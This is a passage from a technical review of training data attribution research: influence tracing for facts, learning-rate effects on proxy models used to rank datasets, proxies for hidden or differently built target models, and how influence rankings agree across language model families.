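Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured a related change over 5,415 facts. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text. For each fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with TrackStar, a method that compares two gradients by cosine similarity after correcting them for curvature. TrackStar also gives less weight to parts of the gradient that all the queries share, such as those that come from the question's wording.

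For each query, Chang and colleagues recorded the position of the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact. A query scores 1 if that sentence ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third and so on, and they averaged these scores over all queries. The average rose with model size and during training, and reached 0.365 for the largest model. They suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the relevant fact.

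Part of the rise may instead reflect how many of the facts each model had learned. The three models answered correctly on 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the full set of facts from which the researchers drew the queries. The researchers scored the true answer even when a model would have given a different one. A small model that has not learned a fact may have no particular source for it, and its ranking is then weak evidence of how a larger model learned it.

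Even in the largest model, the sentences that stated a fact were often not the ones that affected the answer most. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten sentences raised it by 0.90% on average, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%. BM25, a standard keyword search, was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, with an average score of 0.592, but its top ten sentences raised the probability by only 0.41%.

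The test measures how the finished model responds to more training, so it does not identify which text originally taught the fact. It still shows that how convincing a text looks is poor evidence of its influence, since BM25's top results would look more convincing than TrackStar's.

### Removing a type of sentence from the training data

To check what models had learned from the training text, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and trained two models, one with the sentences that contained it and one with those sentences removed. They analysed only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences are plausible sources of those correct answers, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

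They trained models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To test grammar, they paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one and scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct one minus its influence on the incorrect one. After training on 5.6 billion tokens, 86% of the top ten training sentences contained the tested pattern for "there are few cars", where only certain quantifiers can follow "there are". The share was about 50% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself".

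For reflexives, the share was much higher in the models with less training data. The largest model's top sentences more often gave indirect support. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both link a male noun to a male pronoun. This resembles the shift from shared words to related content that Grosse and colleagues described. For the other three patterns, the share changed only modestly with the amount of training.

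The smallest models had hardly learned the rule for reflexives, so their results need careful interpretation. With 68 million tokens, the model trained with reflexives chose the right sentence 58.1% of the time, and the model trained without them 61.7%. Only the first model answered 276 of the questions correctly, and only the second answered another 312 correctly. Many of the 276 correct answers were therefore probably due to luck rather than the removed sentences, even though sentences with reflexives ranked high. With 5.6 billion tokens, the numbers were 354 and 103, which is much better evidence that the sentences mattered.

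Sindlinger and colleagues also checked how often a top sentence with the right pattern used a different word from the query, such as "anymore" where the query had "at all". With training, this share rose from 0.8% to 3.5% for reflexives, but fell from 24.0% to 17.4% for words like "anymore" and from 6.1% to 1.2% for questions such as "Which girls ran?". It should have risen in all three cases if larger models always drew on more general similarities.

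To study facts, they trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Among its top ten sentences, 66% named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact outright when it was moderately common in the training data. The larger model may have relied more on direct statements, but its passages could also be far longer than a sentence, which made them more likely to include such a statement.

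The GPT-2-style models don't isolate the effect of size either. The models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had about 125 million parameters, while the one trained on 5.6 billion tokens had 356 million, so both size and data changed at the last step. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each amount of data, and some differences between their models may be no larger than those between two runs of the same model.

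## How the learning rate can reverse a small model's verdict on data

Khaddaj and colleagues matched the learning rate to the width of their image classifiers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight adjustment to a language model's learning rate can change which of two datasets looks better.

At AI companies, a data team trains small models on several candidate datasets, usually with identical settings, and recommends the dataset that gives the best result. Another team then trains the large model and tunes its settings to that dataset. This division of work led Wang and colleagues to ask whether the recommended dataset would still win if engineers tuned the large model separately for each candidate.

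### Results for 23 datasets

The 23 datasets included ten mixtures from the Pile, six blends of higher- and lower-rated web pages from the RedPajama-V2 collection, and three existing web collections. The other four were versions of DCLM, one of those three collections, with stricter filters against repetitive text. The proxies were GPT-2 and OPT models with 125 million parameters and a Pythia model with 70 million. The large models were a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a Pythia with 1 billion. For each dataset, the researchers tuned the large models over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

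They ranked the datasets by each model's loss on held-out text from the Pile and computed the Spearman correlation between the proxy's ranking and the tuned large model's. The table gives the results for different proxy settings.

| Proxy setting | Values | Large model | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Standard (0.0003 or 0.001) | GPT-2, 774 million | Below 0.75 |
| Learning rate | Below 0.0001 | GPT-2, 774 million | Above 0.92 |
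| Batch size, at small learning rates | 32 to 256 | GPT-2, 774 million | Above 0.90 |
| Weight decay, at small learning rates | 0.001 to 1.0 | GPT-2, 774 million | Above 0.90 |
| Tokens per parameter, at small learning rates | 20 to 160 | Pythia, 410 million | Above 0.85 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that rankings are most sensitive to the learning rate. But the figures in the last three rows apply only to small learning rates, so they are weaker evidence that the other settings hardly matter at standard learning rates. The test of tokens per parameter also used only 14 datasets.

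One reversal involved DCLM and a more strictly filtered version of it. The researchers trained the smaller GPT-2 on each dataset at two similar learning rates that engineers might choose. DCLM gave the lower loss and the better average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the filtered version did better on both measures at the higher rate. These results are averages over three seeds, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the reversal.

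The 1-billion-parameter Pythia showed another reversal among the six RedPajama-V2 blends. At a learning rate of 0.003, the blend with 70% higher-rated pages looked best. When each blend was trained at its own best rate, the blend with 50% higher-rated pages had a loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70% blend. Blends with more higher-rated pages needed higher learning rates, so any fixed rate favoured some blends over others.

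### Why a larger step can change the order

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals using a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the training data, *v* the gradient of the validation loss, and *H* the Hessian of the validation loss. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η*g*. A second-order expansion then gives

change in validation loss ≈ −η *v*·*g* + ½η² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

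The first term measures the alignment of the two gradients. The second term measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step, and a large positive value means the step overshoots and loses much of its benefit. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but divides the second by four, so alignment determines the ranking when the rate is tiny.

The following numbers are invented. Dataset A has the better alignment, but the loss curves more sharply along its step.

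| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, *v*·*g* | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Curvature, *g*ᵀ*Hg* | 10 | 4 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.060 |
| Best learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Change in loss at the best rate | −0.050 | −0.080 |

A lowers the loss more at a learning rate η of 0.01, and B lowers it more at 0.1. The order changes at η = 2 × 0.2/6, or about 0.067, where the difference in alignment equals half the learning rate times the difference in curvature.

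B also wins when each dataset uses its own best rate, so the ranking at the tiny learning rate is wrong in this example. The best possible change from one step is −(*v*·*g*)²/(2*g*ᵀ*Hg*), which depends on curvature as well as alignment. The expansion explains why a ranking can change with the learning rate, but not why the ranking at a tiny rate should match the one after tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that alignment reflects how similar the training and validation data are for the network, and that this similarity limits what tuning can achieve. This claim concerns long training runs and needs separate evidence.

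### Do different datasets need different learning rates?

In the one-step model, two datasets with the same best learning rate keep the same ranking at every learning rate below twice that value. The ranking can therefore reverse at ordinary learning rates only if the datasets' best rates differ, as they did for the RedPajama-V2 blends.

In other experiments, the best learning rate varied less with the data. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed web text with Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts in many proportions, using models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. The best rate was largely the same for all proportions, though they typically tried only three rates, and just one for their two largest models. In *OptiSelect* (2026), a study of data selection, each of seven optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates) had the same best rate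 with and without selection. That test used 124-million-parameter models and only four rates, so it could have missed small differences. Reversals probably depend on which datasets are compared, and one reversal is not a reason to distrust every small run.

### Training the proxy with a tiny learning rate

Wang and colleagues propose training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for language models means about 0.00001 to 0.000001. With the smaller GPT-2 as proxy and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia as the large model, this raised the rank correlation above 0.95. Choosing from the proxy's top few datasets could raise validation loss by more than 0.25 at the standard rate, but by much less at a tiny one. Tiny rates also made the rank correlation vary less between seeds.

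The comparison between learning rates is more informative than the 0.95 correlation itself. Ten of the 23 datasets came from the Pile, which also supplied the validation text. A proxy can probably detect easily that these datasets resemble the validation text more than other web pages do, which would raise the correlation at every learning rate. The largest target model was also only about 14 times the size of the smallest proxy.

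To test their explanation, the researchers added up the gradient alignment over the first 2,000 training steps for each dataset. The sums for the 125-million and 774-million-parameter GPT-2 models had a rank correlation above 0.98 at small learning rates and above 0.8 at standard ones. The proxy's sums also predicted the tuned large model's ranking with a correlation of about 0.88, even at higher learning rates, where the correlation for the proxy's actual loss fell below 0.4. This supports the idea that alignment is similar across model sizes and that something else disturbs the small model's ranking. It doesn't show that the curvature term is responsible, because a higher learning rate also leads the model to different weights, which changes all the later gradients.

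How low the rate must be depends on the datasets. From the expansion, Wang and colleagues derive the upper limit

η ≤ Δ / (λₘₐₓ(*G*² + σ²/*B*))

where Δ is the smallest difference in alignment between any two datasets, λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of *H*, *G* is the largest gradient length, σ² is the largest gradient variance and *B* is the batch size. Datasets with nearly equal alignment need a lower rate. Rounding sets a floor, since 32-bit arithmetic loses updates smaller than about 0.0000001 to a weight near 1. The limits they estimated from short warm-up runs fell within the range where the proxies ranked datasets well.

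A tiny learning rate does not correct every fault of a small run. Zhou and colleagues found that small runs can also mislead because they repeat scarce text less often than the full run. For their 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share of web text appeared to be zero in a run with a sixteenth of the tokens, but it was 85% in the full run. When they shrank the Wikipedia collection so that the small run repeated it as often as the full run, the error fell from 85 percentage points to 10. Wang and colleagues never repeated text within a run, so their results don't apply to this problem.

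### What the theorem requires

Wang and colleagues also prove that a small learning rate preserves the ranking of two datasets in random feature models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training changes only the second. The proof assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent on fresh batches of data.

Each dataset must cover the whole range of possible inputs, and its answers must be free of noise and exactly learnable by an infinitely wide network. Fitting those answers must also be, in the limit, the best way to lower the validation loss, and the two datasets must differ in the lowest loss they allow. If the network is wide enough and trains for enough steps *T*, the two expected losses have the same order as in an infinitely wide network at any learning rate between *c*/*T* and a fixed upper bound, where *c* is a constant that depends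 on the datasets.

The lower end of that range matters because the network must train long enough to nearly fit its data, even at a small learning rate. The language models in the experiments did not reach that point at tiny rates, which Wang and colleagues call impractical for complete training because progress is so slow. The experiments therefore succeeded with models that had learned much less than the theorem requires. The frozen first layer also prevents networks of different widths from learning different features, and such differences are one likely reason that evaluations of data differ across real models of different sizes.

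### From datasets to single documents

The same expansion applies to one document. If its gradient is *u* and the rest of the batch has the summed gradient *g*, including the document changes the effect of the step by

−η *v*·*u* + η² *g*ᵀ*Hu* + ½η² *u*ᵀ*Hu*

The first term is the learning rate times a gradient dot product, which TracIn adds up over training with the opposite sign. The middle term, which first-order scores leave out, depends on the other documents in the batch. If near-copies already push the parameters the same way and the loss curves upwards in that direction, the document helps less.

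The omission usually causes only a small error in a single step. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) measured errors on GPT-2 of under 10% for the first-order estimate and under 4% for the second-order estimate. A 10% error can still change the ranking of documents with nearly equal scores, and small errors may build up over thousands of steps.

The high agreement across model sizes is less likely to carry over to single texts. The correlation of 0.98 is for sums over thousands of batches, compared with the gradient of a broad validation set. For single texts, Khaddaj and colleagues found much weaker agreement between language models of different sizes. Wang and Wu's group also did not test whether a tiny learning rate improves scores for single texts. It might make those scores more stable, but a model trained this way may not have learned the fact or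 habit that an investigator wants to trace.

The choice of optimizer also affects the scores. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which rescales each parameter's update using a running average of its past squared gradients. The step no longer follows the plain gradient, so the dot product is only an approximation even at a tiny learning rate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated each example's average effect when added to random subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.058. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since values from retraining are very unstable. Within a single Adam run, scores from the plain-gradient formula correlated at 0.84 with the measured one-step effects, while scores from a formula adapted to Adam correlated at more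 than 0.99.

A document's effect also depends on when it appears in training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments in which a 630-million-parameter model received a fixed amount of mathematical text late in training. When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was better. The same reversal occurred in a model with 2.99 billion parameters. The first-order term may explain part of this, because text that arrives when the learning rate is nearly zero barely changes the weights.

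A closed model's optimizer, learning rates and data order are usually unknown. This matters less for ranking whole datasets, because the tiny-rate method is meant to predict the results of a well-tuned model, and the company has presumably tuned its own. But scores for single documents depend on the settings of the actual run, including the learning rate when the model trained on each document, so an outsider who computes them on an open model has to assume that the closed model was trained with similar settings.

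## Attribution for a hidden target model with a different architecture

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well attribution works for someone who has the target model's training data but not the model itself. This could be a data provider who wants a share of a company's revenue in proportion to what their data contributed. They have to guess the model's design, train a proxy on the same data, and use the proxy's scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it belongs to the target's architecture family, and that its size matters less, but some of their own results fit this conclusion poorly.

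### What the outsider knows

Zhang and colleagues divide a model's design into its family, such as ResNet or transformer, and the details within that family, such as the number and width of the layers. They consider five situations:

| What the outsider has | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| The family, and answers to queries | Guess the details, and train the proxy to copy the target's outputs |
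| The family only | Guess the details |
| Answers to queries only | Guess the whole design, and train the proxy to copy the target's outputs |
| Neither | Guess the whole design |
| The full design, but no compute for training | Use an untrained or pretrained model of that design |

Suno AI, a commercial music generator, is their example of a model that offers only answers to queries.

In all five situations, the outsider also has the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution is not well defined without it, because there would be no known set of examples to score. They add that laws increasingly require disclosure, and that the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. But a summary does not contain the documents an outsider would need to score. Every trained proxy in the study was trained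 on the same examples as its target, or fine-tuned on the same examples in the case of GPT-2. The results therefore apply when only the design is unknown, which is an easier problem than attribution for a closed model usually is.

### Testing a proxy's scores on the target

The study has three target models. The first is ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on 5,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. The second is a six-layer Music Transformer, trained on 5,000 examples to generate piano music. The third is GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 samples of Wikipedia text.

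For each target, the researchers computed TRAK scores on several proxies, averaging over ten models of each design, or five for GPT-2. They then retrained the target on 50 random halves of the data and used its outputs to calculate the LDS, which therefore measures how well a proxy's scores predict the target's outputs. The distillation column shows results for proxies trained to copy the target's outputs.

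| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS, ordinary training | LDS, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target: ResNet-9** | | | |
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Convolutional network without residual connections | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
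| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| **Target: Music Transformer, six layers** | | | |
| Six layers | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Three layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Nine layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| **Target: GPT-2** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
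| TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

The proxies with the target's design, which reached an LDS of 0.32, show how well TRAK does when the outsider guesses everything correctly. That score is normal for TRAK. Park and colleagues reported 0.20 with five models on the same cats-and-dogs task and 0.19 with 100 models on ImageNet. The score falls short of a perfect 1 partly because of randomness in training, since Zhang and colleagues trained only one target network on each half of the data. The other proxies are therefore best compared with 0.32. TinyResNet kept about two thirds of that predictive power with 1.5% of the parameters.

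The paper gives no error bars. With 50 retrained networks, the rank correlation for one test image has a standard error of about 0.14. Averaging over 500 test images reduces this error, but it is unclear by how much, because all the images share the same 50 networks. A drop from 0.28 to 0.10 is probably not noise, but small differences in the table could be.

### Does the architecture family decide?

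The best evidence for the family explanation is the comparison between TinyResNet and the convolutional network without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it). TinyResNet has about a quarter as many parameters, but its LDS was 0.21, while the other network's was 0.14. The MLP and logistic regression, which have no convolutional layers, scored even lower.

ResNet-18 is also a residual network, but its LDS was lower than the plain network's. It has four stages of two residual blocks each. The deeper ResNet-9 has 0.15 million fewer parameters out of 11 million, which is the size of ResNet-18's usual first stage. This suggests that the two networks differ mainly by that stage. If so, adding it would have cut the LDS from 0.28 to 0.10.

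Zhang and colleagues say this gap arises because the deeper ResNet-9 is closer to the target's architecture. That may be true, but it changes the claim. An outsider who knows only that the target is a ResNet could easily choose ResNet-18, one of the most widely used ResNets.

The nine-layer Music Transformer is a clearer exception because it differs from the target only in its number of layers, which the researchers themselves give as an example of a detail within a family. Removing three of the six layers lowered the LDS by 0.01, but adding three lowered it by 0.17. The paper does not explain why. In both exceptions the proxy was deeper than the target, so an outsider might do better to guess too few layers than too many. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and the three-layer result may not hold for other kinds of model.

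### Different effects or poor scores

A proxy's low LDS may come from real differences between the two models or from errors in the proxy's own scores. If the proxy's scores relate to the target only through the proxy's own behaviour, then roughly

LDS on the target ≈ LDS on the proxy × correlation between the data's effects on the two models

ResNet-18's LDS of 0.10 could mean that its scores predict retrained ResNet-18s as well as ResNet-9's scores predict retrained ResNet-9s (an LDS of 0.32), but the data's effects on the two architectures correlate at only 0.31. It could equally mean that the data affects both architectures in the same way, but TRAK's scores for ResNet-18 reach an LDS of only 0.10 even on ResNet-18 itself. A better attribution method could help only in the second case.

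Retraining ResNet-18 on the same 50 halves would help tell the two apart, but Zhang and colleagues retrained only the targets. There is some reason to suspect the method, because they used the same TRAK settings for all the ResNet-9 proxies, including 512 dimensions for the compressed gradients and 20 passes through the data. Wang, Deng and colleagues studied how such settings affect attribution. They found that scores from a network after five passes through the data gave the best LDS for an MLP on MNIST but a poor one for ResNet-9 on cats and dogs. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, for reasons they could not explain. TRAK's accuracy also depended on the combination of damping and gradient dimensions. Settings that suit ResNet-9 may therefore work less well for a deeper network.

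An earlier experiment avoided this problem by measuring influence through retraining alone. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 ResNet-50 classifiers, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. A training image's influence on a test image was how much more often the networks classified the test image correctly when trained with the training image than without it. They then repeated the procedure with ResNet-50 again and with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, the last two of which belong to different families of convolutional network.

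All four architectures had largely the same high-influence pairs of training and test images. The remaining differences closely followed differences in accuracy. Even two sets of runs with the same architecture, ResNet-50, shared only about 82% of their high-influence pairs.

This result suggests that accuracy may explain some of what Zhang and colleagues attribute to the architecture family. An MLP or a logistic regression usually classifies photographs much less accurately than a ResNet, and their paper does not report the proxies' accuracies. But Feldman and Zhang compared only unusually strong effects, of at least 15 percentage points on a single test image. They found about 1,000 pairs of training and test images with effects this strong, and nearly all the pairs above 40 points were near-copies or photographs from the same series. Any accurate network would probably benefit from training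 on a near-copy of the test image. Weaker effects, which make up most of an influence ranking, may depend more on the architecture.

### Why copying the target's outputs did not help

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Here the proxy was the student and the target was the teacher. The training loss was a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty on the difference between the two models' output probabilities. For the image classifiers, the penalty had 99% of the weight.

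The researchers checked that each distilled proxy's outputs on the test set were closer to the target's than those of the ordinary proxy, but attribution barely changed. After distillation, the LDS rose for eight of the 15 proxies in the table, fell for six and did not change for one. The largest gain was 0.03, for the narrower ResNet-9. Distilling the target into a network of the same design changed the LDS by 0.008, so most of the other changes are too small to interpret.

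Zhang and colleagues point out that two models can give similar outputs but have very different gradients. Suppose one model computes *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ from two inputs, and another computes *ax*₁ + 10*cx*₂, with *c* = *b*/10. Their outputs are the same for every input, so no query could tell them apart. Suppose also that the query is (1, 1) and the documents are P = (5, 0) and Q = (0, 1). Ignoring the size of the error on each, which is the same in both models, the gradient dot product gives P a score of 5 in both models, but it gives Q a score of 1 in the first model and 100 in the second, which reverses the ranking.

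The inverse Hessian would cancel this difference because it corrects for the scale of each weight, and TRAK includes a similar correction. But networks with different layers differ in more than scale. Chlenski and colleagues found a related gap for input-based explanations in tests that included commercial models.

The LDS also depends on how the target would change if it were trained on other data, and matching its outputs after one training run gives little information about that. Training students to copy the target may even hide the effect of the data. TRAK trains each of its models on a random half of the images. If the target was trained on all of them, its outputs carry information about the half a student doesn't see, so a student that copies those outputs depends less on which images are in its own half.

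Feldman and Zhang took the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-100 and trained only a new final layer on random subsets. These models were as accurate as the full network, at about 76%, but their influence estimates were very different from those of networks trained entirely on the subsets. Only 38 training images strongly affected the models' accuracy on those same images, compared with 18,099 for the fully retrained networks. The features already contained what the network had learned from the images missing from each subset.

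### Scores from a model that has not seen the data

To cover the case where no compute is available for training, Zhang and colleagues scored the Wikipedia samples with the original GPT-2, which had not been fine-tuned on them. This gave an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for the fine-tuned model. The original GPT-2 was clearly no worse, but its lead is probably not meaningful, since the paper gives 0.169 elsewhere for what appears to be the same fine-tuned model.

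They also used each set of scores to choose 60% of the samples and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the selection. Both selections gave a lower evaluation loss than a random one, and they were about equally good.

One reason is that the target was fine-tuned from the original GPT-2. The original model's gradients determine the first steps of fine-tuning, and a short run may not move the weights far enough to change the gradients much. The scores can therefore predict a sample's effect before the model has learned anything from it. An outsider who knows which open model a company fine-tuned could use this result. It is much less relevant to a model the company pretrained itself, because the outsider would not have the starting weights, and random starting weights contain no knowledge of language.

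Even untrained networks gave somewhat informative attribution scores. On untrained networks for MNIST and for cats and dogs, TRAK's LDS was above zero and improved when the researchers averaged over more networks. Influence functions and TracIn did worse than TRAK but better than chance, while representer points did no better than chance. In another test on small networks, removing the highest-scoring images changed the predictions of retrained networks more often than removing random images did, even when the scores came from an untrained network.

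An untrained network has learned nothing, so these scores must reflect the images, their labels and the structure of the network. Two similar photographs tend to have similar gradients both before and after training. Some of a proxy's LDS probably comes from such similarities, which might also be found by comparing the images without any model. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well a simple measure of similarity predicts the target's outputs. Without that baseline, an LDS of 0.05 or 0.10 is weak evidence that the proxy learned from the data in the same way as the target.

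The GPT-2 experiments also provide little evidence about pretraining. The researchers traced influence only to the fine-tuning samples, which all the proxies shared. DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, so its high LDS is not surprising. The 3-million-parameter proxy was pretrained on simple children's stories, so it differed from the target in both size and pretraining data, and either could have lowered its score.

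### Building a proxy from the target's weights

An engineer with access to the target model can build the proxy from it instead of guessing. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a two-stage method called IProX, which aims to reduce the compute needed to choose fine-tuning data for a large language model.

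In its first stage, IProX compresses the target by replacing a layer's weight matrix *W* with the product of two thinner matrices, *A* and *B*. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while a pair with an inner dimension of 500 has 4 million in total. The standard way to choose *A* and *B* is singular value decomposition, which keeps *AB* as close as possible to *W*. In a test on a small network, this method preserved the loss fairly well at mild compression, but the ranking of influence scores deteriorated much faster.

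IProX instead weights each error by its effect on the loss. Let *h* be the layer's input for some example and δ the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. An error *E* in the weights changes the loss on that example by about δᵀ*Eh*. The same error therefore matters more where inputs are usually large and the loss is sensitive. To keep the average square of this quantity small, the method chooses *AB* to minimise

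‖*C*δ^½ (*W* − *AB*) *C*ₕ^½‖²

where *C*ₕ and *C*δ are the average values of *hh*ᵀ and δδᵀ over a small sample of data. Chen and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the smoothness of the network, a small average effect also limits how much the layer's influence scores can change.

The second stage trains the compressed model to match the target's gradients. The two models have different numbers of parameters, so the method first converts the target's gradient *G* for each layer into gradients for the compressed model's matrices *A* and *B*, which are *GB*ᵀ and *A*ᵀ*G*. A distillation penalty also keeps the two models' outputs close. Together, the stages took less than ten minutes for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with about 90 minutes to compute influence scores on the full model.

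To test the proxies, Chen and colleagues scored a collection of instructions, fine-tuned the target on the top 5% and measured its average result on three benchmarks. The table compares the smallest IProX proxy in their main experiment with an existing smaller model from the target's family.

| Target | Existing small model | Result | IProX proxy | Result | Result with target's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
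| Llama3.2-3B | 1B | 47.35 | 1.3B | 47.54 | 49.05 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1B | 44.12 | 1.6B | 45.65 | 45.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7B | 63.81 | 1.5B | 64.18 | 64.69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5B | 59.06 | 3.3B | 60.43 | 61.22 |

IProX did better for all four targets, but its proxy was smaller than the existing model only for Qwen3-4B, and for Qwen2-7B it was more than twice as large. When the researchers removed 90% of the parameters of the compressed layers in Llama3.2-3B, the result fell to 46.67, below the existing 1-billion-parameter model's result.

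Starting from the target's weights was not enough to make a good proxy. When the first stage used standard singular value decomposition, the 1.3-billion-parameter Llama proxy's result dropped to 44.94, well below the existing small model's, even though the proxy still went through the second stage.

These benchmark results don't measure how closely a proxy's scores match the target's. A perfect copy of the target's scores would select the same instructions and so give about the same result. The Gemma proxy gave a better result than the target's own scores, so it must have selected different instructions. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) left IProX out of its comparison because IProX's scores were too poor a match for the scores it aimed to reproduce. *Influcoder* computed its scores from the gradients of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights used in fine-tuning, whereas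 IProX uses the gradients of the model's main weights. The mismatch may therefore come partly from the two definitions of influence.

Kachler and colleagues trained a small text encoder to reproduce the target's influence rankings directly. With 300 training samples, the encoder matched the rankings of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model better than two existing methods did when run on smaller Qwen3 models. It was much less accurate on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

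An outsider cannot use either method on a closed model. Influcoder needs the target's gradients as training labels. The first stage of IProX needs the target's weights, layer inputs and gradients, and the second stage also needs the gradients. An outsider could attempt only the distillation penalty, and only if the company's service returned output probabilities.

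## Language models from different families trained on the same data

An outsider without the target model's weights will usually use an open model from another developer as a proxy, and that model will have its own design, pretraining text and way of splitting text into tokens. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares influence scores across such models fine-tuned on the same data. The models are OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3.5-2B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

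### Four rankings of 64,000 examples

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the same 64,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They wanted to find the pairs that affect whether a model declines questions nobody can answer reliably, such as when AI will take over the world. They matched 300 such questions with short refusals and used EK-FAC to estimate how giving each training pair slightly more weight would change the average log-probability of those refusals. If a pair has a positive score, giving it more weight should make the model decline more often.

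For each model they took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which was declined because she is fictional. A low-scoring example was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar or whether the model didn't know, and the answer was a comparison of the two pieces.

The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top examples (664) and 49.5% of their bottom examples (792), while two random sets of this size would share 2.5% (40) on average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the two models' scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 to produce this much overlap in the top 2.5%. Khaddaj and colleagues found far lower rank correlations between language models of different sizes.

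Differences between the two studies probably favour the OLMo models. Luo and colleagues ranked a small set of instructions rather than a huge pretraining corpus. The OLMo models also come from one developer and probably learned from similar pretraining text. Agreement between models from different families was generally lower.

Luo and colleagues did not compare rankings from two runs of the same model with the data in a different order, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between the OLMo models comes from their size. Fine-tuning starts from fixed pretrained weights, so two runs of one model would probably agree more than Karthikeyan and Søgaard's randomly initialised image classifiers did.

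### Examples with opposite signs

More troublingly, Gemma's bottom set shared 15.2% of its examples with OLMo2-1B's top set, 14.0% with OLMo2-7B's and 12.5% with Qwen's, each at least five times the overlap expected by chance. The 243 examples shared with OLMo2-1B's top set are among those that most encourage the model to decline according to OLMo2-1B's scores, but among those that most discourage it according to Gemma's.

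Errors in the estimates could cause such reversals, but reversals can also happen when every score is correct, because the models behave differently before the training. Suppose a training answer is half a refusal, and training on it moves a model's probability of declining towards 0.5. A model that declines with probability 0.2 would then decline more often, and one that declines with probability 0.8 would decline less often. Luo and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain Gemma's ranking, but they did not test this.

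The overlap figures also show why a list of "influential" examples should include the sign of each score. If an outsider ignored the signs, these 243 examples would count as agreement between Gemma and OLMo2-1B. Yet OLMo2-1B's scores would support the claim that these texts taught Gemma to decline, while Gemma's own scores would contradict it.

### Rewriting answers with another model's ranking

Luo and colleagues tested whether the scores had practical value by changing the selected examples and retraining each model from its base version. In one test, they kept the instructions but replaced the answers with refusals. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable test questions that each model then declined, with the examples selected using that model's own ranking.

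| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
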